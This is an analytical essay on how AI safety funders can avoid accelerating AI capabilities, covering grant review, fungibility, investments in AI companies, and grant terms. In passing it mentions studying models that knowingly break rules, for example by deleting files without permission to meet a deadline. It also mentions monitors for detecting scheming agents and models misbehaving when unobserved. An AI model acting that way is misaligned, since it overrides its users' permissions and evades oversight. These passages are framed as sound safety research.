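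The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. This subject is itself dual-use, because an agent that understands what others want can find a fair bargain more easily but can also deceive them more easily. Allan Dafoe and colleagues discussed this danger in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the 2020 paper that helped to establish the field. Reviewers of this research have to ask whether a skill helps cooperation more than it helps coercion, as well as whether it makes models more capable overall.

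### Two tests for a proposal

Scope rules leave so much to judgement that a funder also needs a way to examine individual proposals. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their questionnaire for researchers to attach to their own papers, but a funder could also send it to applicants.

Seven of its 15 questions need written answers. The first four cover how the work would reduce existential risk, which dangers it addresses directly, which it affects indirectly (for example, by making safety features cheaper), and a future situation where it could prevent large-scale loss of life. In the ninth, researchers explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities. In the tenth, they must describe a way it could speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer. In the last, they can add doubts and clarifications.

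The other eight questions are boxes, and a tick is a warning. The table applies them to the instruction-following project.

| Question | A tick means that | Instruction-following project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The results are fragile, for example because nobody has tested them on leading models | No tick if the team uses a recent, strong model |
| 6 | No practical system could ever do the task much better than people | Perhaps, since careful people already follow clear instructions well |
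| 7 | The method depends heavily on expert supervision or human reliability | Probably, since people write the corrected examples |
| 8 | The method costs a lot of capability or commercial value | No tick |
| 11 | The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | Tick |
| 12 | The work helps with a general goal, such as efficiency, planning, helpfulness or "executing clear instructions" | Tick |
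| 13 | In people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | Probably, for complicated instructions |
| 14 | Safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities | Tick |

The project does badly on questions 11 to 14, which concern spillover, and its goal appears almost word for word in question 12. It does well on question 8 for the same reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika included that question because developers are unlikely to adopt a burdensome safety method unless regulation forces them to. Adversarial training, which trains image models on inputs designed to fool them, shows the opposite pattern. It gets a tick on question 8 because it lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most real-world image classifiers don't use it. A method with no ticks on any of these questions would have to place little burden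 on developers without making their models more capable.

The answers depend heavily on who fills in the form. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed it for several papers, including two of their own. One of these two presents a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. For that paper, they had changed a popular software library so that GPT-2 could generate text more efficiently. They acknowledged that this contributed to capabilities research. Question 12 lists efficiency, but they left it blank because other tools already offered similar speed-ups. That is a reasonable judgement, but a grant applicant could use the same argument for a much larger gain.

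Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world as a whole. The paper contains no technical method. They wrote in answer to question 10 that it would speed up AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. Yet they ticked question 14, perhaps because its wording includes advancing "the study of AI". A funder who counted ticks would therefore have been warned about a philosophical framework but not about faster software, and would have ranked these two papers the wrong way round on this point.

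Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that anyone can sort individual projects by their effects. Important research often connects subjects in ways that nobody foresaw, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. Alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how hard alignment is. He also thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to matter beyond them.

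Ngo therefore looks for two traits in research. The first is a focus on the worst case, which is rare and serious misbehaviour, especially when a model expects that nobody will notice. Most machine learning research tries to improve average performance. The second is a scientific approach that studies a model's cognition, such as its internal representations and goals, as well as its behaviour. Ngo compares today's machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists described what animals did and thought science could not study their mental states. Research with both traits is at the alignment end of Ngo's spectrum, and engineering work that improves average performance is at the capabilities end.

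By these criteria, the instruction-following project is near the capabilities end, because the team would measure an average failure rate and try to lower it through training without studying why the model fails. Ngo's criteria and the questionnaire therefore give the same result for the original proposal.

They give different results if the team revises the proposal. Suppose the researchers plan to search for rare situations in which a model understands a rule and breaks it anyway, for example by deleting files without permission to meet a deadline, and to study what happens inside the model when it does. The new proposal has both of Ngo's traits. But it still gets a tick on question 12, which covers anything that facilitates research towards executing clear instructions, and perhaps one on question 14.

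The disagreement also goes in the other direction. If the team instead wrote a separate program to intercept every deletion command and ask the user for permission, questions 11 to 14 would probably all stay blank. Ngo would give it credit for dealing with the worst case but rank it below the study of the model's internals, because it involves no science of cognition.

Ngo's criteria give the better answer for the revised proposal. Its spillover is likely to be ordinary, and by the break-even calculation ordinary spillover is rarely a good reason to refuse a useful project. The questionnaire can show that spillover exists, but not how large it is. Ngo's criteria have a different weakness, because work on a model's cognition can also produce insights that help capabilities researchers, as the research on induction heads did. Ngo makes an exception for the science of optimisers, which he expects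 to be useful mainly for designing better ones. This exception counts against the Stanford project that UK AISI funded, although its team also hopes to predict which solutions training will find.

Grantmakers should judge whether the proposed research looks useful, not what the researcher intends, partly because an applicant who wants to relabel a project can change its stated motive more easily than its research plan. In a discussion of Ngo's criteria, one participant proposed that research counts as alignment research if its main goal is to make AI aligned, since people usually state their motives and effects are hard to predict. Ngo replied that this would include a team that trained a frontier model to study its safety. He also worried that grants would go to people who had learned the right phrases. The participant agreed that grantmakers should judge the research instead of the intent.

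### Outside reviewers and appointed critics

A funder can reduce its disadvantage by asking people who know the field. NSF usually sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts, whom its staff check for conflicts of interest. In the safety programme, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the reviews and read the results, but NSF made the decisions. This arrangement protects applicants from a donor's favouritism, but it is slow. NSF aims to answer within six months, which is a long time in AI research.

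A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose that in the second year of the earlier example, a proposal needs approval from two reviewers who each approve 80% of genuine projects and 20% of relabelled ones. If their errors are independent, they will both approve 64% of the genuine projects and only 4% of the relabelled ones. The funder would support about 19 genuine projects and 3 relabelled ones, and the relabelled share of funded projects would fall from 37% to 13%. The second reviewer would only have to read the 38 proposals that the first one approved. But if both reviewers trust the same well-written introduction, the second may catch almost none of the relabelled projects that the first one missed.

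Independent review is difficult to arrange because the people best able to recognise a useful training method often work for companies that would benefit from it. In the first round of the Alignment Project, UK AISI allowed each of its funding partners, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, to review and score applications by its own criteria. Engineers at those companies could probably tell better than a civil servant whether a method would improve a commercial model, but they might also see that improvement as a reason to support the method.

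Experts can disagree about even the best-known research. In the discussion of his criteria, Ngo said that Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Another participant thought Olah's work was almost irrelevant to alignment. If these two people reviewed an interpretability proposal, the funder would learn very little from their average score and much more from their written reasons.

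UK AISI also gave each shortlisted team about four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor, then had a panel without the sponsors assess it. Excluding the sponsors keeps them from voting for projects they have come to like. But a sponsor has probably learned more about the team's plans than the panel can find in the proposal, and the sponsor's advice may have made a relabelled project more convincing. The panel could ask each sponsor for a short factual note on who else might use the results, without giving the sponsor a vote.

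Adversarial review goes further by paying someone to argue against a proposal. Guest and colleagues recommend formally trying to find flaws in safety efforts before funding them. The tenth question on Hendrycks and Mazeika's form is a mild version in which researchers criticise their own work, but an outside critic has less reason to be gentle. For the instruction-following project, the critic might name three companies that could use the training data, estimate how much it would improve their products, and check whether they already have something similar.

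A determined critic can think of a way any project could cause harm, though. When Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for a method of detecting hidden malicious behaviour in models, they suggested that reliable detection might lead armed forces to trust AI more and put it into weapons. For their own work on anomaly detection, they suggested it could strengthen totalitarian regimes. Both harms are possible, but a funder who refused every project that could conceivably cause harm would fund nothing. The critic should therefore have to estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be, so the funder can compare it with the break-even point.

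Adversarial review takes time and exposes a proposal's ideas to more people. If a proposal contains a cheaper way to train large models, sending it to ten experts makes the method more likely to leak. A funder would do better to appoint one trusted critic for the few proposals that involve new architectures, training methods or general research tools, and to review the rest in the ordinary way.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

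A funder can avoid some of these individual judgements by refusing to fund a whole category of research. The US government did this from 2014 to 2017 with some gain-of-function research in virology. The disputed kind changes a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to find out which natural strains could start a pandemic. In 2011, news emerged that two teams had created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, federal laboratories reported a series of safety failures involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, and that October the White House announced the pause on new funding.

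The category covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. Researchers could still study and test natural strains, as long as the tests weren't likely to have this effect. The government also asked people who already had grants for work in this category to stop it voluntarily.

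The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects. Some had little to do with the fear of a man-made pandemic. For example, ordinary mice don't become ill with MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines. This work fell inside the category because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal. NIH eventually allowed 10 projects to continue. The other 11, eight on influenza and three on MERS, remained ineligible until the pause ended.

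The phrase about reasonable expectations was open to interpretation, and applicants had the most to say about what their own experiments would do. In 2016, NIH asked whether the pause applied to a grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that its combined viruses were unlikely to become more dangerous, and offered to stop if any of them grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH accepted this and let the work go ahead. In 2021, NIH said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that should have triggered a review. EcoHealth disputed this.

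The government used the pause to commission a long study of risks and benefits and to ask a federal advisory board for a better rule. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review of projects "reasonably anticipated" to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with exceptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Officials sent only a handful of projects to this review and approved two of the paused influenza projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2023 that the health department still hadn't explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. In May 2025 a presidential order again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote another policy.

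The episode shows that a funder can stop a category of research quickly, but that its first definition will probably cover projects it didn't mean to stop. Nearly half of the paused projects eventually went ahead. NIH also had two advantages that an AI safety foundation lacks. It could begin with a short list of viruses, whereas almost any method for training models might improve their capabilities. It also funded so much of the field that many researchers had no other source of money. If a foundation refuses to fund a promising training method, an AI company may pay for it instead.

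A foundation could still copy the form of the rule, which named an expected result rather than a topic or motive. It might refuse any project it reasonably expects to make general-purpose models substantially cheaper to train, or to produce a better architecture for them, and let applicants request an exemption. The instruction-following project would remain eligible, and so would most interpretability research, including work whose later use nobody planned, such as the study of induction heads. The Stanford optimiser team would have to get an exemption or drop its test of faster training.

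## Choosing which organisations and people to fund

A scope rule covers only the proposed project. Most recipients also have other money, other projects and staff who will one day work somewhere else, and a grant can affect all of these. Funding identical proposals from an AI company and a small nonprofit can therefore have very different effects.

### Fungibility

Suppose an AI company plans to spend $10 million of its own money on safety research next year, and a foundation then gives it $5 million for the same purpose. The company might keep to its plan and spend $15 million in total. Or it might use the grant to pay for half of the planned work and spend the $5 million this frees on something else. This ability to shift its other money is called fungibility.

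| What the company does | Its own safety spending | Total safety spending | Money freed for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | $10M | $15M | none |
| Cuts its own spending by half of the grant | $7.5M | $12.5M | $2.5M |
| Cuts its own spending by the whole grant | $5M | $10M | $5M |

In all three cases, the company can honestly show the foundation receipts for $5 million of safety research. The first and last rows differ only in what the company would have spent without the grant, which the receipts don't show. Even the company's managers may not know that amount if they set next year's budget after hearing about the grant.

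Fungibility wastes grant money more than it speeds up capabilities. In the second row, the grant adds $2.5 million to safety research, which is 0.5% of a $500 million field. Even if the company spent all of the freed money on capabilities, it would add only 0.0025% to a $100 billion field. In the last row, though, the grant adds no safety research, so even a tiny contribution to capabilities makes it harmful on balance.

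The problem is worse when companies share one resource among all their activities. Gan quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan's model starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the laboratory had 100 units of computing power and a donor gave it five more for safety research, but it divided them in the same proportions, capabilities research would gain 2.5 units, customers 2.25 and safety research only 0.25.

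A donor would struggle to check this from outside. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its computing power as a total and doesn't assess it workload by workload. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report several measures, including how they allocate computing power. In the company's first published estimate, safety took about 6% of its research computing power, but this relied on rough labels for a single week in July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort. A donor could still watch whether the figure rises after a gift, if Anthropic keeps publishing it and labels the work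 in the same way.

Gan asks where a company should find the computing power if a regulator demands more safety research. In the main version of the model, capabilities research is the better source once it takes up more than about 64% of the total, because cutting it then causes little delay for customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although this includes free users and internal use. On those figures, the best way to expand safety research would be to shrink capabilities research. A donor who pays for the expansion spares the company from making that cut.

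The size of AI companies' budgets also limits what a donor can change. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, by Gan's account, so a $5 million grant would cover about two hours of that spending. A company this size can afford any safety project that a foundation would normally consider. If it hasn't funded one, its managers probably lack the staff or the interest, and a grant helps only if it changes one of those.

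Independent groups that work only on safety are better recipients in this respect, because they have no capabilities budget to shift money into. Their other donors may give less as a result, but if those donors support another safety group instead, the money stays in the field. University laboratories are in between. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $2.6 million over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt's group could buy computing power for safety research. The group had no product to subsidise, but computing power bought for one experiment can usually run others.

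### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant went to an organisation that mostly did capabilities research. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the foundation's decision to give OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. The foundation instead proposed a partnership and general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Under the partnership, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

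The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably matter far more than groups that only tried to reduce risk. It also expected close involvement to make safety research more respectable and create better jobs for safety researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

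Another reason was that OpenAI had other large donors, so the foundation worried less about providing too much of its budget. The foundation disliked doing this for any organisation, since the recipient might come to depend on the foundation, and outsiders might hold the foundation responsible for whatever the recipient did. But grants to a recipient with plenty of other money are highly fungible. A funder can rarely avoid both problems, and here the foundation chose less responsibility and less control over how its money was used.

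Critics objected immediately. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant exceeded all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

Whether the $30 million sped up AI depends on where OpenAI would otherwise have found the money. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, wrote about this years later on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers. He gave essentially no weight to the idea that OpenAI would never have started without the grant, because it already existed. He thought it would probably have had to raise its next round of money and create its for-profit company somewhat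 before 2019. The original donors might also have given more, since they had pledged up to $1 billion.

One reader replied that with less money, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from investors, and that giving up a board seat suggested it needed the money. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely offer board seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had presented the offer as an invitation rather than as a way to close a deal.

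Another reader compared research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. But for an organisation that can already afford 300 draws, 30 more raise the chance of success by only about 1.3 percentage points. Moskovitz rejected the analogy because he thought OpenAI could have raised another $30 million without a breakthrough. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors pay for a good story and modest progress.

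OpenAI's behaviour mostly supports him. In early 2018, less than a year after the grant, OpenAI announced that it was looking for more funders to pay for more staff and computing power. The grant probably brought its later models forward by very little, though the announcement doesn't prove that OpenAI would have found other funders in 2017.

The board seat is harder to judge. Karnofsky was one of four directors in early 2018, which gave the foundation an unusual amount of formal power for $30 million. Moskovitz said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but added that a director's influence is hard to establish and that legal limits might prevent a fuller account. A participant in the same discussion recalled a foundation employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, but confidentiality rules kept these secret,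 so outsiders can't check the claim.

Personal ties complicated the partnership from the start. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. After the Amodeis left to start Anthropic, Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at the foundation, joined the board that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. The seat was less valuable than its formal power suggested, because directors needed the support of employees and investors to use that power.

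Hoffman identified the funder's endorsement as the main thing OpenAI received from the grant. People worried about AI risk may have been more willing to work at OpenAI, and less willing to criticise it, once the field's main funder had a director there. Nobody has measured this effect. The endorsement would also have been the hardest part of the grant for OpenAI to replace, since few of the many donors with $30 million had the same reputation among safety researchers. A funder considering a similar partnership should therefore worry less about what the money will buy and more about which talented people will join the organisation because of the grant.

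### Investing in Anthropic

Some donors went further and bought shares in an AI company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. The investors knew they were paying for capabilities research. In Anthropic's announcement, Dario Amodei described the goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Anthropic said its next round, which raised $580 million, was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to AI safety. Tallinn also took part in that round.

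Tallinn had already put money into DeepMind and many other startups. He explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". If a company is going to raise $124 million anyway, an investor who worries about risk can take the place of one who doesn't. The company grows no faster, and the worried investor gains some influence and a share of the profits to give away.

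This argument depends on other investors being ready to step in. Tallinn has argued that prominent AI researchers have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI. But most of those companies raised money after ChatGPT had made investors eager. In 2021 a new laboratory with no product was a more unusual investment, so replacing $124 million might have taken longer or required the founders to give up more of their company. By the latest rounds, investors were competing to get in, so one more made almost no difference.

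Another weakness in the argument is that an investor whom the company could easily replace does little harm by investing but can't expect much influence either, since the founders can take someone else's money if the investor makes demands. By 2023, Tallinn was disappointed. He said "Plan A failed" and complained that people at AI companies were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem.

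One person declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $1 billion because they did not want to suggest that another AI laboratory was a good idea. They expected no influence from investing, because a separate entity would have held the investors' shares and its manager would have kept the votes. Others thought the refusal achieved little, because a small investor could buy shares and still criticise the company in public. Critics of investing replied that companies tend to leave outspoken investors out of later rounds, and that much of Anthropic's early staff joined because people who cared about safety seemed to approve of it. If that is true, safety-minded investors helped the company grow in a way that ordinary venture capitalists could not have, as Open Philanthropy may have done for OpenAI.

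The best argument for investing in a company like Anthropic is the profit. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Even if later rounds had reduced an early investor's stake by two-thirds, $1 million invested at a $1 billion valuation would have become more than $400 million. An ordinary investment would have given a donor far less to spend on safety. But the shares were hard to sell for years, and Tallinn has acknowledged that his plan to invest and then give the proceeds away works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon. The profits may also go to something other than safety. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its stake in Anthropic went towards repaying creditors.

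### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A funder that gives no money to AI companies can still help to start one. Epoch AI received much of its early money from Open Philanthropy, and many people concerned about AI risk used its forecasts. In April 2025, one of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI developers can train and test agents. Its eventual aim is to automate all work.

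Habryka, who had clashed with Christiano over RLHF, thought the announcement all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capabilities work. Others saw it as a betrayal of donors who had funded forecasts to make AI safer. The founders had not hidden their opinions, however, which weakens this charge against them. Barnett, for example, had publicly argued in 2023 against an indefinite pause in AI development.

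Technology investors funded Mechanize, so safety donors did not pay for its products. But those donors' grants had helped its founders do the research that built their reputations, learn in detail what limits AI progress, and meet their future backers. Some of this would have happened anyway, because all three founders could have found work elsewhere and other startups were already selling training environments to AI companies. Without Epoch, Mechanize might never have existed, but AI companies would probably have bought similar environments from someone else.

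The grants also paid for years of public data that governments, journalists and safety researchers still use, including Epoch's work on benchmarks. The departure of three people doesn't erase that benefit, but it suggests that a funder should consider what an organisation's people believe about AI as well as what it publishes. A forecaster who expects fast automation and welcomes it can produce excellent forecasts, but is more likely than a worried colleague to start a company based on them.

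### Where trained people go

Fellowships and training programmes make the same problem more common, because their purpose is to produce skilled people. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for several months. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% worked or interned on alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one reported working on capabilities.

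That result is encouraging, but over half the alumni didn't answer, and those who had moved to capabilities research may have been less willing to say so. The answers also depend on how people see their own jobs. Someone who trains a company's next model to be more helpful and less harmful could honestly tick the box for alignment.

Even a complete survey would not show what a programme had changed, because it would not show what participants would have done without it. Two fellowships with 100 participants each could have the same results even if one recruited machine learning engineers, many of whom would otherwise have taken jobs in capabilities research, and the other recruited mathematicians who had never considered working on AI.

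| | Engineers | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers without the fellowship | 20 | 5 |
| Safety researchers after it | 70 | 70 |
| Capabilities researchers without the fellowship | 40 | 0 |
| Capabilities researchers after it | 15 | 15 |
| Change in safety researchers | +50 | +65 |
| Change in capabilities researchers | −25 | +15 |

An alumni survey could find 15 capabilities researchers from each of two fellowships, even if the first had drawn 25 people away from capabilities and the second had added 15. The second may still deserve funding if it also added 65 people to safety research, because they would be a much larger share of that small field than the 15 would be of the capabilities field. A programme could estimate how many of its alumni would have entered each field without it by following up applicants it only just rejected, since they resemble those it only just accepted.

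Many trained researchers join the safety teams of AI companies. OpenAI argues that companies are uniquely able to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. That is an advantage for some topics, such as testing whether a new training method prevents deception in the strongest models. However, people can be fungible, like money. If a company has decided to employ 50 safety researchers, a fellowship graduate fills one of those places, and the team improves only as much as the graduate is better than the next candidate. With a good supply of trained people, the company might create a 51st place, or hiring might just become cheaper.

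Some grantmakers think a lack of independent funding sends more of these people into capabilities jobs, as Chan argued in 2023. Pay was already one cause then. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum compared a graduate student's stipend of $35,000 a year with a new software engineer's pay of $123,000, a difference of $440,000 over five years. The same writer calculated that a purely selfish researcher should give up only about $16,000 to work on alignment, if they valued their own life at $6.5 million and saw a 5% chance that their work would reduce the risk of dying from AI by five percentage points.

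Most safety researchers care about other people too, so the calculation mainly shows that self-interest won't bring anyone into the field. The pay gap has grown enormously since then. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's about 5,300 employees had holdings worth more than $10 million after the share sale. New staff can't expect the same gains because they will get their shares at today's much higher price, but no foundation can match such pay.

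A funder therefore can't win over people who care mainly about money, though it can keep those who would rather work independently but need a decent salary, a contract longer than a few months and some colleagues. A two-year job at a safety nonprofit is probably worth more to them than a series of short individual grants, because it offers the security that drew Chan's acquaintances to Anthropic.

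Selecting individuals also means predicting what they will do after the grant ends. Their past jobs and published opinions give some indication, as does any past decision not to pursue or publish a result because it would help capabilities. But a funder who demands the right opinions will lose good researchers with unusual views. It makes more sense to require strong evidence of commitment only from people whose work could easily become a company, such as those who build training environments or general research agents. A talented theorist who joins a capabilities team after two years is a smaller loss, since the team could usually have hired someone else.

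### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

Donors worried about AI sometimes fund people who might help build it, but AI companies also fund safety research. The AI Safety Fund, for instance, which is financed jointly by AI companies and charities, gave more than $5 million in one round to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It funded Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, SecureBio to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and FAR.AI to study the gap between models' safety and the strength of attackers.

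None of these projects seems likely to make a model much more capable. The more serious objection to company money is that it can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers they publish. A company gains from research that resolves its customers' complaints or makes its products look carefully tested, but not from a finding that its best-selling model is too dangerous to sell. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid looking for such a finding, in which case the company doesn't have to suppress it.

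This objection applies more strongly to the AI Safety Fund now than it did at first. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, originally managed the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies themselves, took over. The remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security. The Forum may choose these projects well, but its members now have an interest in both the research and the choice of who does it.

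OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project shows how an AI company can fund safety research with less influence over which projects are chosen. UK AISI had already built the selection process, and outside experts had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI stated that its money wouldn't affect that process and would only allow more of the vetted projects to go ahead. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, it paid for about 12 of the 60 projects. The projects cover subjects far from OpenAI's products, such as complexity theory and economics, and the researchers answer to a government body that doesn't depend on OpenAI for its budget. Earlier partners had more influence because they could score applications.

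OpenAI paid for Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and there may have been nothing wrong with the score. But outsiders had to trust the two organisations with the most to gain from the score, which defeats much of the purpose of an independent benchmark.

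Shareholders could soon provide far more than the companies do. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. The founders' promise was worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale. Giving a tenth of that to AI safety over ten years would provide about $1.1 billion a year, more than half of what all the main private funders together expect to give in 2026. Employees may also give, although many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

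A donation of existing shares doesn't pay for capabilities research, because the company gets no money when a charity sells them. But owning shares in AI companies could bias the donor's judgement. A donor with $1 billion in AI shares might be considering a $2 million grant to a group that campaigns for strict limits on training. If the campaign has a 10% chance of lowering the value of the shares by 5%, the donor's expected loss is $5 million, two and a half times the size of the grant. Employees who own shares face similar pressure when their company considers a pause.

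Donors who have promised to give everything away still have a conflict of interest, even if they have no personal stake in the share price. They would have $5 million less for their other causes, and if they believe those causes will save lives, they may see that as a very good reason to avoid the grant. Selling the shares and buying a broad range of other investments removes most of the conflict, but donors who expect AI companies to keep growing are reluctant to do this because they would give up any further gains.

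A second reply is that the money would otherwise do less good. If safety researchers refuse it, the companies and their shareholders will keep it or give it to less controversial causes, and the field will have fewer people who can spot a dangerous system. This is persuasive for most technical research, because an interpretability tool works equally well whoever paid for it, and other researchers can test it. It is much less persuasive for work whose value depends on readers trusting it, such as an audit of a company's newest model or advice to a legislator on whether to restrict it.

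Even so, few large donors are free of this conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have funded much of the field, both invested in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's budget depends on the value of OpenAI. An auditor that refused money from anyone with AI shares might have to rely on government grants and small donations. Governments have their own reasons to want a strong AI industry, but ministers don't personally lose millions of dollars when an auditor's report lowers a company's share price. Foundations with diversified investments could help most by funding the audits and policy work that shareholders are least suited to fund, and leaving more of the ordinary technical research to donors who hold AI shares.

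## Setting grant terms and checking the results

After choosing a recipient, a funder can still decide what the money is for, when it arrives and what happens if the project changes. The *Grant Funding Agreement* from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is a detailed public example. DSIT, which funds UK AISI, uses this template for the Alignment Project grants it pays for itself. The template doesn't mention capabilities, but several of its terms could help a funder limit spillover.

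### Restricting, paying and stopping

A restricted grant pays only for an agreed project. DSIT's recipients may not change the funded activities or use the grant to subsidise their other research. The research agency ARIA (2024) also restricts individuals' grants to the agreed project. Such terms stop a team from openly spending a safety grant on something else. They do little about fungibility, since the team can still move its own money. They also do nothing about spillover from the agreed project, so the instruction-following team could make a model much easier to sell without breaking any of the terms.

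Strict limits on changing direction can also block good research. If the team discovered in its third month that models sometimes understand a rule and break it anyway, it ought to study that instead. Under DSIT's template, it would need a signed amendment first. A better rule for most safety grants would allow ordinary changes and require approval only for a new architecture, training method or general research tool.

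Some funders leave the research direction open and rely on the researcher. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, describes a $50,000 grant to John Wentworth, whose earlier safety work had impressed the fund, for six months of general research. The fund's managers passed it to a private donor because they thought open-ended research might stray beyond what a charity could pay for.

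Instalments limit how much a funder can lose. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) usually paid in one lump sum, but could split larger grants over several years and make each payment depend on meeting the previous milestones. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has done the work and reported on it. If the instruction-following team drops the safety part of its $800,000 project after seven months, a foundation that paid a lump sum has paid all $800,000, one that pays $200,000 at the start of each half-year has paid $400,000, and one that pays monthly in arrears has paid at most about $230,000.

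Payment in arrears is hard on small organisations. DSIT's grant recipients can claim a month's costs only after the month ends, and the department then has 30 days from approval to pay. A team spending $33,000 a month would often be waiting for about $80,000. A university can cover that easily, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. This is presumably why AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

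Milestones also track a project's progress, but not whether that progress is in safety or capabilities. A team that finds a cheaper way to train models may meet every deadline. If a milestone is a higher safety score, the agreement should require the gain on the same model, with the same training computing power and no rise in ordinary accuracy. A short grant gives the funder another chance to reconsider. The AI Safety Fund's call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), limited projects to one year and $500,000.

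Funders can give computing credits instead of cash. The UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for the Alignment Project. A team can't pay salaries with credits, but it can use them to train almost any model, and the provider's bill lists the hours used but not their purpose. UK AISI can also offer more restrictive credits, which only cover using a finished model through its developer's online service. With these, a team can test whether the model follows rules, but can't train a new one from scratch. It could still ask the model to write training software.

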